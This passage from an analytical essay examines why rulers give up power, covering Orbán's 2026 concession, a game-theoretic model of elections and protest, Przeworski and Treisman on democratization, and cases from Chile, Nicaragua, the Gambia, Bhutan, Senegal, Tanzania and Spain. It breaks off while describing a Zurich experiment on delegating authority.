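Africa's recent history also suggests that circumstances matter more than character. Daniel Posner and Daniel Young, cited by Dixon and Landau, found that in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, 70–75% of African leaders who lost power did so through coups, assassinations or other force. Between 2000 and 2005, after most countries had adopted term limits, only 19% did. Competitive elections had spread in the same period and the Cold War had ended, so term limits can't explain the whole drop. But the drop was probably too quick to be explained by a new, more modest kind of politician.

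The best evidence of restraint comes from strong presidents who did not try to extend their limits. Lula had an approval rating of about 80% when he left office at the end of 2010, and presidents with much less support have tried to change their constitutions to stay. He might have failed if he had tried, since in 2007 the Senate rejected a tax extension amendment that he badly wanted. He also gave up less than a president who faces a permanent ban. His chosen candidate, Dilma Rousseff, succeeded him, and the constitution let him run again after a gap, which he did successfully in 2022.

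## Viktor Orbán in 2026 and rulers who lose elections

A ruler who loses an election may have expected to win and has to decide within hours or days whether to accept the result, while a president finishing his last permitted term has known for years when he must leave. Viktor Orbán, who had governed Hungary for 16 years, accepted defeat on the night of 12 April 2026, when officials had counted only about half the votes.

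### The concession

Orbán first became prime minister in 1998, lost office in 2002 and won it back in 2010. In 2026 his party, Fidesz, faced Tisza, led by Péter Magyar, who had belonged to Fidesz for twenty years before he broke with it in 2024. Turnout was close to 78%, the highest since the fall of communism.

Orbán conceded in a speech to his supporters less than three hours after the polls closed, according to Michigan Public's *Hungary's Viktor Orbán concedes defeat, ending 16 years in power* (2026). He had already phoned Magyar to congratulate him. Daily Sabah's *Orban concedes landmark defeat in Hungary elections* (2026) reported that he called the result "painful but unambiguous" and promised to serve the country from opposition. Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats in the final count, according to ECPS's *Explaining Hungary’s Paradox*. The party needed 133 to change the constitution on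 its own.

Orbán's own electoral rules enlarged Tisza's majority. Scheppele (2026) explains in *How Viktor Orbán Loses* that rural constituencies had as few as 30,000 voters while some urban ones had 90,000, and that a party that won enough of the countryside received extra seats. Fidesz was strong in the villages and expected its opponents to remain divided, but several smaller parties stood aside, and Tisza won 93 of the 106 constituencies. Fidesz won about 40% of the vote but less than a third of the seats.

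### Why observers expected Orbán to resist

*Turning Point 2.0* (Dóka, 2026) reports that hardly any analyst had predicted Orbán would concede on election night. Observers thought he might postpone the election, declare a state of emergency or blame foreign interference for the result. Hegedüs (2026), a political analyst, ranked five scenarios before the vote. He thought a clear opposition victory was most likely, but rated both a rigged election and a "constitutional coup" as more likely than a Fidesz win in a free vote.

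The government had already used the police and the secret service against its opponents. Madlovics and Magyar (2026), in *The Defeat of Viktor Orbán’s Mafia State*, describe how the secret service tried to infiltrate Tisza. After Péter Magyar threw a man's phone into the Danube during a quarrel at a nightclub, police sent divers to find it, and Fidesz politicians called for a full investigation. He escaped prosecution because he was a member of the European Parliament, which refused to lift his immunity. (Bálint Magyar, the article's co-author, is a former education minister who shares the new prime minister's surname.)

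Orbán also had legal means of staying in power. His government had been ruling by decree under a state of emergency for years. A constitutional amendment that took effect in late 2022 allowed it to declare an emergency even over non-violent protests, and to use the army inside the country. In March 2026 the authorities stopped a Ukrainian bank's convoy, seized its cash and gold, and alleged that the money was for Tisza. Madlovics and Magyar think Orbán could have used such claims to annul the result, as Romania's Constitutional Court had done with a presidential election in 2024.

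Hegedüs asked whether Orbán could risk losing. Members of his government and the businessmen around it could face prosecution for corruption, although Orbán denied the accusations against him. But Fidesz controlled a network of rich private foundations that would survive a change of government and help him plan a return. Spotmedia's *Hungary braces for a post-election battle* reported that his supporters cited his departure in 2002, and his comeback eight years later, as proof that he would accept the voters' decision.

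### What Orbán kept

Orbán kept control of his party, Fidesz. On 13 June, 729 of 737 delegates voted to re-elect him as leader, according to B.T.'s *Orbán er genvalgt som Fidesz-leder trods nyligt valgnederlag* (2026). Nobody ran against him, although some former loyalists had pressed him to leave politics. He took full responsibility for the defeat and told the delegates he would never give up. Fidesz also kept its local organisations and media allies. Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026) warned in April that the new government would face a "highly organized adversary".

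By the autumn this remaining power looked much weaker. Magyar's two-thirds majority let him change the constitutional rules that Orbán had written to protect his appointees, which a government with an ordinary majority could not have done. Euronews' *Fidesz considers a future without Orbán* (2026) reported that in August senior figures were leaving Fidesz and insiders were discussing whether to dissolve it.

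The fear of prosecution was also realistic. In September the prosecutor general asked parliament to lift the immunity of two of Orbán's former ministers. He made the same request about Péter Magyar in a separate case, so the prosecutors were not pursuing only one side (Marin 2026, *Surpriză în Ungaria*). By the end of the month two Orbán-era ministers were in detention, according to Euronews' *Magyar's 'Operation Purge' takes shape with high level detentions* (2026). Orbán has called a corruption investigation into Fidesz fabricated and an excuse to crush the party (Diena.lt's *Viktoras Orbanas*). Whatever the merits of the cases, his circle has been in more danger since leaving office than most defeated governments in Europe. Unlike Putin in 2008, Orbán gave up real power when he left.

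### Explanations for the concession

Madlovics and Magyar argue that Orbán conceded because he could not have suppressed the protests that would have followed a refusal. Alexander Lukashenko stayed in power in Belarus after a stolen election in 2020 because his security forces were willing to beat, arrest and torture protesters. Orbán had less reason to count on his security forces. In 2025 his government banned the Pride parade in Budapest, hundreds of thousands of people marched anyway, and the police did not use force to stop them. Shortly before the election, a police captain and an army captain publicly turned against the government. The army captain claimed that 90% of personnel wanted political change.

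Madlovics and Magyar think money explains this lack of loyalty. The government gave soldiers, police and intelligence staff a bonus worth six months' pay just before the vote. But unlike their counterparts in Russia and Iran, they had no continuing share in the regime's wealth, so they had little to lose if the regime fell.

The Pride march is useful evidence because the police could have used violence and chose not to. But Orbán had little to lose by letting a parade pass, and he might have pushed the police much harder if his own position had been at stake. The 90% figure is one defector's estimate. Madlovics and Magyar do not cite any order that the police or army refused, so their argument depends on a plausible guess about what would have happened.

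Other writers give more weight to the size of the defeat. Dóka thinks Orbán did not dare to challenge such a clear result. Tzelgov (2026), in *Populism ends with a phone call*, agrees, and adds that hundreds of foreign observers were in the country and that the European Union was withholding money from the government. After a narrow defeat, Orbán could have demanded recounts and disputed individual constituencies. Végh, in *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy*, argues that large-scale fraud or repression would also have carried a longer-term risk, because Orbán's government had relied on elections for its legitimacy and on foreign investment for growth.

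Orbán's defenders offer the simpler explanation that Hungary was still a democracy and he accepted the voters' decision. The European Conservative's *Orbán Defeat Dismantles Brussels’ False Narrative About Hungary* (2026) argues that the opposition could not have won two-thirds of the seats in a closed system. Tzelgov rejects a similar argument from supporters of Israel's government, who concluded that Orbán must be a democrat at heart.

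People who said that Orbán could not lose an election were wrong, as the defenders say. Officials in a state he had controlled for 16 years recorded a landslide against him. But an election can be unfair even if the count is honest. Fidesz had most of the media on its side, as well as public money and constituencies weighted heavily in its favour. In *How Hungary Escaped Electoral Autocracy*, Kelemen (2026) objects to the conclusion that Hungarian democracy was simply working, since Tisza won despite rules designed to stop it. In *The Post-Populist Dilemma*, Mounk describes governments that tilt the contest heavily in their own favour without quite making elections meaningless, which fits the facts better than either "democracy" or "dictatorship".

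Orbán's acceptance of a heavy defeat is weak evidence that he would have accepted a narrow one. His departure after losing a close election in 2002 is more relevant. It is some evidence that he respected majority rule, but he had governed for only four years, controlled much less of the state and had less reason to fear prosecution than in 2026. He also declared after the 2002 defeat that the homeland could not be in opposition, which casts some doubt on his commitment to democracy.

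The landslide probably made the loyalty of the police more doubtful, since officers are less willing to confront a crowd when they know most of the country agrees with it. Orbán may also have had some respect for elections. His exit was only partly voluntary, because staying would have required force that he may not have had.

### A model of elections and protest

*Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power* (Little, Tucker and LaGatta, 2013) uses a mathematical model to explain why a ruler might obey an election result even if he has no respect for elections. If he leaves after the vote, he gets a payoff of *y*, which is between 0 and 1. If he stays, he gets 1 − *r*, where *r* is the share of citizens who protest. He therefore leaves when he expects *r* to be greater than 1 − *y*.

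Suppose *y* is 0.3 for one ruler, perhaps because he expects to go to prison, and 0.7 for another, who expects a comfortable retirement. The first ruler leaves only if he expects more than 70% of citizens to protest, while the second leaves if he expects more than 30% to.

| Expected share protesting (*r*) | Payoff from staying (1 − *r*) | Ruler with *y* = 0.3 | Ruler with *y* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
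| 0.2 | 0.8 | Stays | Stays |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Stays | Leaves |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | Leaves | Leaves |

These shares look absurdly high because *r* refers to the people who might plausibly protest, not the whole population. Even on high estimates, less than 1% of Russians joined the protests of 2011 and 2012. Little and colleagues add that the citizens in the model could also be members of an elite with the power to remove the ruler, which would make the model relevant to generals and party bosses.

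In the model's terms, Madlovics and Magyar think Orbán expected a high *r*. People who call him a democrat are in effect saying he had a high *y*, since a man who respects elections would find leaving less painful than clinging to power. The argument is hard to settle because both explanations lead to the same decision, and outsiders can see only the decision.

Little and colleagues also explain where *r* comes from. A citizen who dislikes the ruler gets some satisfaction from protesting, but he also pays a cost, such as a day's wages, and runs a risk of arrest or injury. The risk falls as the crowd grows. If *d* is how much he dislikes the ruler, he protests when

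*b* × *d* > *c* + *k*(1 − *r*)

where *b* is how much he values expressing his dislike, *c* is the fixed cost, and *k*(1 − *r*) is the risk, which disappears if everyone joins in.

In an invented example, *b* = 1, *c* = 0.1 and *k* = 1. Ten per cent of citizens are angry enough to protest whatever happens, and another ten per cent like the ruler and will never protest. The remaining 80% dislike him moderately, with *d* = 0.5. If they expect only the angriest people to turn out, *r* is 0.1 and the downside of protesting is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 for each of them, twice the benefit of 0.5, so they stay at home. If they expect one another to come, *r* is 0.9, the downside falls to 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and they all go. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, even though people's opinions of the ruler are the same in each case.

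A ruler with *y* = 0.3 and a ruler with *y* = 0.7 would both leave if they expected 90% of citizens to protest, and both would stay if they expected 10%. The outcome therefore depends on what citizens expect of each other, and an election rule can settle those expectations. If everyone knows that a ruler who loses must leave, his refusal is an obvious signal to protest, and each citizen can assume that others understand it the same way. Theorists call such a signal a focal point because it lets people converge on the same choice without discussing it. A ruler who foresees the protests leaves on election night, so they never take place, and their absence is no evidence that he left out of principle.

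The rule does not work on every ruler. In the same example, a ruler with *y* = 0.05 would stay even against a protest of 90%, because he would almost certainly lose everything by leaving.

Accounts of Hungary's campaign describe similar coordination. Ésik (2026), in *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán*, writes that villagers kept their faces blank when politics came up, because local Fidesz bosses had power over jobs. Tisza's signs and growing rallies showed them how many of their neighbours agreed with them. Elections also seem dangerous for autocrats in general. Carl Henrik Knutsen, Håvard Mokleiv Nygård and Tore Wig, whom Tzelgov cites, found that authoritarian regimes were five times as likely to collapse in election years as in the years that followed.

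In the model, a legal rule can coordinate protest only if the result is informative and citizens are not too polarised. If people distrust the count, they learn little from it about what others think. If they are very polarised, they act on their own feelings and pay less attention to what others will do. In either case, each result leads to only one likely level of protest, and the point at which the ruler gives up may be far from 50% of the vote. He might stay after losing or fall after officially winning. In Algeria, for example, an Islamist party won the first round of the parliamentary election in 1991, and the army cancelled the second.

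Reliable monitoring makes an election result more informative. In Hungary, volunteers watched polling stations in places with a history of vote-buying, which gave people more reason to believe the count.

Little and colleagues also consider a ruler who can wait for the protest and leave afterwards. His payoff is then *y* − *gr*, where *g* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the protest has hurt him. Once people are in the streets, he prefers leaving to staying if *r* is greater than (1 − *y*)/(1 − *g*). With *y* = 0.7 and *g* = 0.5, this is 60%, twice the level needed to make him leave beforehand. A ruler who is unsure how many people will turn out may therefore wait to find out. If the election rule makes a huge protest almost certain, waiting would only leave him worse off, so he leaves at once.

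Orbán's quick concession fits the version of the model in which citizens coordinate on the rule. It also fits the version in which they don't, because a bad enough result makes the ruler leave in either case and Hungary was very polarised. Little and colleagues illustrate their model with historical examples and do not test it statistically. The model is most useful for showing that an orderly handover does not require a ruler who believes in elections.

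### How often elections change governments

An alternation is a peaceful change of the governing party or leader as the result of an election. The political scientist Adam Przeworski studied around 3,000 elections between 1788 and 2008. By 2008, 68 countries, including China and Russia, had never had an alternation between parties. The earliest alternation in his data was in the United States in 1801, when John Adams handed the presidency to Thomas Jefferson.

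The count of 68 is now out of date. Nigeria had its first alternation in 2015, Malaysia in 2018 and Botswana in 2024.

In countries that held regular elections without a coup or civil war, the first alternation in power took nine elections on average, the second took 3.4 more, and the third another 2.3. According to Przeworski, first alternations are rare partly because rulers seldom lose and partly because those who do lose often refuse to leave office.

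He thinks fear explains much of this. Before any ruler has left peacefully, nobody knows what the winners will do to the losers. A Polish communist reformer once told him that the important question was not whether the party would lose an election but "what we would lose". Once one government has handed over power and survived, its successors have more reason to expect the same treatment. In the model's terms, *y* has gone up. The system also becomes harder to destroy. Przeworski found breakdowns after five alternations in Chile in 1973 and six in Italy in 1922, but none after more than six.

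The falling averages probably exaggerate how much countries learn from experience. Suppose half of all countries change their government at every second election and half at every twentieth, regardless of experience. The first alternation would take 11 elections on average. But few of the slow countries would have had time for a second one by 2008, so most second alternations in the data would come from the fast countries, and the average wait would drop anyway.

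Rulers who lose elections are also subject to a selection effect. A ruler determined never to leave can ban his rivals or falsify the count, and he then appears in the data as a winner. The rulers who do lose are therefore probably more willing to leave than rulers in general, or were more confident that they would win.

Hungarian voters had already replaced their government in 1994, 1998, 2002 and 2010. Orbán gained office in 1998 and 2010 and lost it in 2002, so he knew from experience that a defeated prime minister could return. But the threat of prosecution made his defeat in 2026 more dangerous for him than the one in 2002.

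### Pinochet, Ortega and Jammeh

General Augusto Pinochet had ruled Chile since a coup in 1973. His own constitution required a plebiscite in 1988 on whether he should rule for another eight years, and he lost it on 5 October by 56% to 44%. According to declassified American intelligence documents, he asked the other members of the military junta that night for emergency powers to let the army take control of the capital. They refused. The air force commander, Fernando Matthei, had already told reporters that Pinochet had lost.

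We lack this kind of evidence for Orbán. Pinochet apparently tried to stay, and other commanders stopped him, so his departure is very weak evidence of restraint. He also kept a great deal of power and legal protection, remaining president until March 1990 and head of the army until 1998, when he became a senator for life with immunity from prosecution in Chile. British police arrested him in London later that year at the request of a Spanish judge.

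Daniel Ortega's case is harder to explain by character, because he accepted defeat once and later made sure he could not lose. He led Nicaragua's Sandinistas, a left-wing movement that took power in a revolution in 1979. In February 1990 he lost the presidential election to Violeta Chamorro by about 14 percentage points and conceded the next morning. Years of war against US-funded rebels had ruined the economy, Soviet aid was shrinking, and foreign observers, including former US president Jimmy Carter, had watched the vote. Refusing to leave would probably have meant more war.

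Ortega promised to "govern from below", and he had the means to do it. His brother Humberto stayed on as head of the army until 1995, and before the handover many Sandinista leaders took ownership of houses, land and businesses that the state had seized. Ortega lost two more elections before winning in 2006 with 38% of the vote.

After his return, Ortega removed the ways he might lose again. Friendly judges let him run for another consecutive term in 2011, and his allies in the legislature abolished term limits in 2014. During protests in 2018, police and armed government supporters killed more than 300 people. Before the 2021 election, police arrested seven people who hoped to run against him. Przeworski's argument suggests that surviving a defeat should make a ruler less afraid of the next one. Ortega seems to have drawn the opposite lesson from his 16 years out of office, or perhaps he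 would have prevented his defeat in 1990 too if he had been strong enough.

Yahya Jammeh, who had taken power in the Gambia in a 1994 coup, unexpectedly lost an election to Adama Barrow, a property developer, on 1 December 2016. The next day he conceded on television and telephoned Barrow to congratulate him. On 9 December he rejected the result and demanded a new election.

In between, the electoral commission had corrected an error in its figures, which cut Barrow's lead from about nine percentage points to four. Then a senior figure in Barrow's coalition told the *Guardian* that the new government would prosecute Jammeh within a year. Jammeh complained publicly about the count, but the threat of prosecution was probably more important. If it lowered his *y* from 0.7 to 0.3, for instance, the share of protesters needed to move him would have risen from 30% to 70%. Since both events came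 in the same week, we can't be sure how much each mattered.

Neighbouring countries then made it much riskier for Jammeh to stay in power. Barrow took the oath of office on 19 January 2017 at the Gambian embassy in Senegal, and West African troops crossed the border the same day. The head of the Gambian army, who had earlier declared his loyalty to Jammeh, said his men would not fight them. Jammeh flew into exile two days later.

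## The fourth king of Bhutan and autocrats who opened their own regimes

Jigme Singye Wangchuck, the fourth king of Bhutan, is probably the strongest modern candidate for a ruler who freely gave up real power. He faced no election or term limit. When he abdicated in December 2006, he was 51 and very popular, and he had spent eight years handing power to people who mostly did not want it.

### From the edict of 1998 to the election of 2008

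Bhutan is a Buddhist kingdom in the Himalayas, between India and China, with fewer than a million people. The Wangchuck family has reigned since 1907. Jigme Singye's father created a National Assembly in 1953 and later gave up his veto over its decisions. In 1969 he introduced a rule that a king must abdicate in favour of the next in line if two-thirds of the assembly voted against him. Mathou writes in *Bhutan* (1999) that the assembly held only one such vote, which the king had insisted on, and abolished the rule in 1973, soon after he died.

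Jigme Singye inherited the throne as a teenager in 1972. He set up development committees in the districts in 1981 and in groups of villages in 1991, but he still appointed the ministers and ran the government. On 10 June 1998 he issued an edict giving executive power to a cabinet that the National Assembly would elect. According to Mathou, the king nominated the candidates from among senior officials and decided which post each would have, and the assembly could only accept or reject them. It accepted all six, with between 4 and 20 of its about 140 members voting against each one.

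The king also stopped chairing the cabinet. Some members asked him to put a relative in his place, but he refused, and the ministers took one-year turns as chairman. He revived his father's rule that a two-thirds vote could remove a king. He still controlled the army, and the cabinet had to keep him informed about security. Most assembly members had argued against the change, fearing that elections would bring corruption and factions.

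In 2001 he ordered a committee to write a constitution, and he and the crown prince later discussed the draft with people in all 20 districts. Kaul (2008) notes in *Bhutan* that he made sure the constitution required future kings to retire at 65. It also lets parliament remove a king who wilfully breaks the constitution or becomes permanently mentally incapable. Three-quarters of members must vote for removal, and the voters must then approve it in a referendum. This makes removal harder than under the 1998 rule, which required a two-thirds vote, but the new rule is also harder to abolish. Parliament cannot drop it on its own, as the assembly dropped an earlier rule in 1973, because changing it also takes a referendum.

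In December 2005 the king announced that he would abdicate in 2008, when Bhutan would hold its first parliamentary election. He abdicated two years early, on 14 December 2006, and his 26-year-old son, Jigme Khesar, succeeded him. Sinpeng writes in *Democracy from Above* that members of the elite repeatedly begged the fourth king to reconsider, and that he asked them to organise themselves into parties instead.

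To teach people how to vote, officials held mock elections in 2007 between four invented parties named after colours. The yellow party won easily because yellow is the royal colour. Kaul thinks voters would have rejected democracy in a referendum. In the real election, on 24 March 2008, about 79% of registered voters took part, and one of the two parties won 45 of the 47 seats. Both had promised to continue the king's policies. Soon afterwards, a group of 400 people told the new king that democracy might have come too early.

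### How free the king's choice was

The king could have stayed in power. Sinpeng points out that Bhutan had no large middle class or working class to demand reform. Three-quarters of workers were farmers, and about 70% of adults over 25 had never been to school. The state earned so much from selling hydroelectric power that it collected little in direct taxes, so the king needed less cooperation from taxpayers than most rulers do. He depended heavily on India, which bought the electricity and paid for much of the country's development, but India did not press him to hold elections.

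In December 2003 the Bhutanese army attacked Indian insurgents who had set up camps in the southern forests. Gallenkamp (2012), in *When Agency Triumphs Over Structure*, argues that the king could easily have used this emergency to hold on to his powers, but he let the reforms continue.

His stated reason was that a hereditary monarchy depends too much on one person. However carefully the royal family raised its children, he said, Bhutan would eventually inherit "a King of dubious character". According to Penjore's *Causes and Conditions of Bhutan’s Democratic Transition*, the king thought it best to introduce democracy while the country was peaceful, the economy was growing and relations with India were good. The retirement age and the procedure for removing a king fit these reasons, since both protect the country from a bad successor.

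He also had strategic reasons, and the history of two neighbouring monarchies must have worried him. In Sikkim, a smaller Buddhist kingdom to Bhutan's west, Nepali speakers had come to outnumber the ruling community. Protests broke out against its king in 1973, and India intervened. In 1975 a referendum abolished the monarchy, and India then annexed the country. In Nepal, mass protests in 1990 forced the king to accept parliamentary government. A second mass movement stripped King Gyanendra of his remaining powers in 2006, and Nepal became a republic in 2008.

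Gallenkamp rejects the idea that Nepal's example prompted Bhutan's reforms, because they began long before Nepal's monarchy started to crumble. The reforms did begin long before the events of 2006, but not before those of 1990, which came eight years before Bhutan's king gave up executive power. Sinpeng also doubts that Nepal put direct pressure on the king, but calls his decision "pre-emptive" because he assumed that change would come eventually and wanted it to be peaceful. In 1999, Mathou expected the reforms to strengthen the monarchy, because a king outside everyday politics could act as a last resort in a crisis. Several writers add that democracy could help a tiny state protect its independence from two giant neighbours.

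The king probably wanted both good government and a secure throne for his descendants, and his reforms served both aims. The dynastic motive doesn't make his choice much less free, because nobody was threatening him, and any danger was years away and would probably have fallen on his son. But if that motive was important, his abdication shows foresight as much as a dislike of holding power.

His family also kept considerable power. The king of Bhutan is still head of state and supreme commander of the armed forces, and he appoints five of the 25 members of the upper house. Sinpeng wrote in 2008 that the monarchy had given up rule on paper but that "its power remains in force". That now looks too sceptical, since voters changed the governing party in 2013, 2018 and 2024. Freedom House raised Bhutan's rating from Partly Free to Free in its 2025 report. But the current king, Jigme Khesar, can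 still act on a large scale, and in 2023 he announced a vast new city near the Indian border with its own laws and administration. His father has held no office since 2006 and has never tried to return.

### The expulsion of Nepali speakers

The king's record looks much worse in southern Bhutan, where many people spoke Nepali. In the late 1980s his government began a census there that required people to prove they had lived in the country by 1958. It also enforced northern dress and manners, and stopped schools from teaching Nepali. After large protests in 1990, soldiers and police arrested and tortured many people and drove families from their homes. About 100,000 people, roughly a sixth of Bhutan's population, ended up in refugee camps in Nepal.

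The government said that most of the refugees were illegal immigrants or had left by choice. But many had citizenship papers, and described officials forcing them to sign forms saying they were leaving voluntarily. The king may have resisted conservatives who wanted harsher measures, as Mathou says, but he held full executive power at the time, and Bhutan has let almost none of the refugees return.

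Gallenkamp mentions the crisis mainly as a possible delay to the king's plans, but it also weakens the claim that nobody in Bhutan asked for democracy. Mathou names Nepali speakers in the south as the exception to the country's general lack of interest in politics, and notes that opposition parties formed in exile. Some of the protesters of 1990 had wanted a more representative government. By 2005 many of the people most likely to demand reform were living in camps abroad, so the loyal subjects who begged the king to stay did not represent everyone he had once ruled.

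The expulsions also made elections much safer for the monarchy than they would have been with the population of 1988. If the refugees had been able to vote, a party that distrusted the crown might have won many seats, and the king could reasonably have feared a repeat of Sikkim. There is no good evidence that he drove people out to prepare for democracy, but by the time he gave power to voters, his government had removed many of its opponents from the electorate.

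### Senghor and Nyerere

Two African presidents also gave up power voluntarily in the 1980s, when most leaders on the continent who lost power lost it by force. Léopold Senghor, a poet, had been president of Senegal since independence in 1960. After a struggle for power in 1962, his prime minister, Mamadou Dia, spent more than a decade in prison, and from 1966 Senegal had only one legal party in practice. Senghor allowed limited competition again in 1976. He resigned on 31 December 1980, aged 74, with more than two years of his term left.

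Senghor chose his successor, Abdou Diouf, a civil servant whom he had made prime minister ten years earlier. A constitutional amendment of 1976 let the prime minister take over without an election if the president resigned. Senghor also handed over the leadership of the ruling party, kept no office, and retired to Normandy. Drought and low groundnut prices had damaged the economy, so the job had become less attractive, but nobody was forcing him out.

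Diouf lifted most of the remaining restrictions on parties within months. He then governed for 19 years, until he lost the election of 2000 and conceded. Senegal has had several peaceful handovers since. Freedom House raised it to Free in the same report as Bhutan, the year after President Macky Sall failed to delay an election. Senghor doesn't deserve all the credit for this, but he left a system in which his party could eventually lose.

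Julius Nyerere of Tanzania gave up less at first. He had been president since 1962, had made the country a one-party state in 1965, and had detained opponents without trial. In the 1970s his government moved millions of villagers into new settlements, often by force. He stepped down as president in November 1985, at 63. The economy was in serious trouble, and his departure meant that someone else could make the reforms that foreign lenders were demanding and he had resisted for years.

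Until 1990 Nyerere remained chairman of the ruling party, which chose the only presidential candidate, but he could not control everything. He is said to have wanted the diplomat Salim Ahmed Salim to succeed him, but the party nominated Ali Hassan Mwinyi, the president of Zanzibar. In 1986 Mwinyi reached the agreement with the International Monetary Fund that Nyerere had refused to sign.

Staying on as party leader can also go badly for a former president. Ahmadou Ahidjo of Cameroon resigned as president in 1982 in favour of Paul Biya but kept the party leadership. The two men fell out within a year, Ahidjo went into exile, and a court sentenced him to death in his absence.

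In 1990 Nyerere encouraged Tanzanians to discuss allowing other parties. A government commission found that nearly 80% of the people it heard from wanted to keep the one-party system, but it recommended change. The government legalised opposition parties in 1992. As in Bhutan, the leaders introduced competition that most people had not asked for. Nyerere still had enough influence in 1995 to help Benjamin Mkapa win the ruling party's nomination.

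Nyerere helped to establish that Tanzanian presidents retire, and his first three successors each left after two terms. But his party has never lost control of the state, and his successors have used that control much more harshly in recent years than they did at first. Freedom House lowered the country from Partly Free to Not Free in its 2025 report. In the election that October, with the main opposition leader on trial for treason, President Samia Suluhu Hassan officially won about 98% of the vote, and security forces killed large numbers of protesters. Freedom House cut Tanzania's score by another seven points for that year.

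### Treisman's study of democratizations since 1800

These leaders are famous partly because they seem unusual. *Democracy by mistake* (Treisman, 2020) can help check whether they are, because it examines why autocratic regimes became freer in every case Treisman could find between 1800 and 2015. He used eight existing definitions of democratization, which differ in how far a country must move and whether it must end up a full democracy. Together they produced 316 candidate episodes, and he excluded 46 that matched no identifiable democratic reform, leaving 270.

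For each episode, he wrote a summary based on histories, memoirs, newspapers and diplomatic cables. He then judged whether the facts fitted any of five theories in which rulers choose democracy because it serves their interests. In these theories, rulers want to prevent a revolution by promising to share wealth, to motivate citizens to fight a war, to win new voters against a rival faction, to reduce corruption, or to settle a long conflict that neither side can win. He also judged whether the ruler's mistakes helped bring about the change. He rated each answer from "very probably no" to "very probably yes", and his main results count only those rated "probably" or "very probably" yes.

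At least one of the five theories fitted 22–39% of cases, depending on the definition of democratization. Mistakes contributed to democratization in 67–85% of cases. The two groups overlap because a ruler can cause a crisis by mistake and then negotiate his way out, as Augusto Pinochet did in Chile after losing his plebiscite. Only 6–15% of cases fitted a theory and involved no earlier mistake.

Treisman defines a mistake as a choice that gave the regime a worse chance of survival than some other choice the ruler could have made. He does not count cases where a ruler knowingly risks his position to avoid bloodshed. The table shows six of the ten kinds of mistake he looked for, with the average share of democratizations to which each contributed.

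| Mistake | Average share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alienating the army or security services | 26% | Alfredo Stroessner of Paraguay groomed his son to succeed him, and army colleagues overthrew him |
| Violence that strengthened the opposition | 22% | Police shootings in Bangladesh in 1990 set off nationwide protests |
| Mishandling an election or referendum | 22% | Diouf underestimated his opponents in 2000 |
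| A major failure of domestic policy | 18% | Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti televised his wife's lavish ball to a hungry country |
| A major failure of foreign policy | 17% | Leopoldo Galtieri of Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands and lost |
| Choosing a hidden reformer or a weak defender of the regime | 8% | Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos |

On average, 23% of the democratizations were deliberate, meaning that the ruler made no clear mistake and announced the reforms before anyone had replaced him. A choice can be deliberate without being very free, as when a king grants a parliament because he fears a revolution. Treisman also includes rulers who reformed because of foreign occupation or international pressure. The share who could comfortably have kept their regimes as they were must therefore be lower than 23%, and perhaps much lower.

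Even an exact share would not measure how often autocrats choose to open their regimes, because the study covers only regimes that opened and leaves out rulers who could have shared power but never did.

The figures for mistakes also deserve some caution. Treisman classified the cases himself, knowing how each one ended. A research assistant reclassified 14 of them without seeing his results and put 13 in the same category, but she worked from the same sources. A single mistake is enough to put a case in the main group, and the list of mistakes includes conceding too much or too little and using too much or too little repression, so it is easy to find a mistake by any ruler who fell.

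As a precaution, Treisman rejected about 7% of possible mistakes because imagining the alternative required changing too much earlier history. He also found two or more mistakes in about half of all cases, so removing one would often make no difference, although this may partly reflect how easy mistakes are to find. Rulers who stay in power also make mistakes, and without studying them we can't tell how much mistakes raise the chance of democracy. Treisman says explicitly that he makes no general causal claims.

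The broad finding is still believable, because in many cases the ruler was obviously trying to keep power. During the Paris uprising of 1848, King Louis-Philippe's new prime minister begged him to extend the vote from about 0.5% of the population to 0.8%, as Treisman recounts in the magazine Asterisk. The king refused, lost his throne and fled to England in disguise. France then held an election in which almost every man could vote.

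### Juan Carlos and successors whom the old regime misjudged

Franco had ruled Spain as a dictator since winning its civil war in 1939. In 1969 he named Juan Carlos, a grandson of the last king, as his successor, and the prince swore to uphold the principles of the regime. Franco died in November 1975. The following July, Juan Carlos appointed Adolfo Suárez, a career official of the dictatorship, as prime minister. Suárez persuaded Franco's own parliament to vote for free elections, which took place in June 1977. The constitution of 1978 left the king with a largely ceremonial role. When officers seized parliament in February 1981, Juan Carlos went on television in uniform to oppose them, and the coup collapsed.

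Treisman classifies Spain as a case of democratization by mistake, but it was Franco who made the mistake. Juan Carlos deliberately gave up powers that Franco had left him. He wanted to save the monarchy and thought it needed modern political institutions to survive, and one of Jigme Singye's likely motives was similar. Greek voters had abolished the throne of Juan Carlos's brother-in-law, Constantine, in December 1974. Juan Carlos was also under more pressure than Jigme Singye. Spain had large strikes and active illegal parties, and the European Community would not admit a dictatorship. He might well have lost his throne if he had tried to rule as Franco had, so his choice was less free.

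Choices of this kind contributed to 7–12% of democratizations. The Soviet leadership picked Mikhail Gorbachev to strengthen communist rule, and one of his colleagues later complained that they had realised what was happening "far too late". Taiwan's ruling party expelled Lee Teng-hui after he had democratized the country as president. In Indonesia, B. J. Habibie had shown no particular liking for democracy before he succeeded the dictator Suharto in 1998 and allowed free elections. Not all of these leaders showed restraint, since Treisman includes some who became reformers only after taking office and some who were simply bad at defending the regime.

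Restraint often came from a successor whom the old regime had misjudged. Franco had every reason to choose carefully and had known Juan Carlos since the prince was a boy. He still failed to predict what Juan Carlos would do once nobody had authority over him, partly because the prince would have risked losing the succession by disagreeing in public.

People hoping for a ruler who will give up power can misjudge a candidate in the same way. When Yoweri Museveni became president of Uganda in 1986, he said that Africa's problem was leaders who wanted to stay too long, but he was still president in 2026.

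## Experiments on whether ordinary people give up authority

Most rulers wanted power and beat rivals to get it, so they may be a poor guide to how everyone else would behave. Economists and psychologists have studied ordinary people by giving volunteers some authority and watching whether they give it up. The authority is trivial, but the researchers know almost exactly what each volunteer stood to gain by giving it up, while historians can only guess at this for a ruler.

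### A card game in Zurich

For *The Lure of Authority* (2013), Fehr, Herz and Wilkening recruited 504 people, mostly students in Zurich, to play a computer game in pairs. The computer randomly made one player in each pair the "principal" and the other the "agent". The principal began every round with the right to choose one of 36 cards. One card lay face up and gave each player 10 points. Among the 35 face-down cards, one gave the principal 40 points, another gave the agent 40, and the rest gave nothing.

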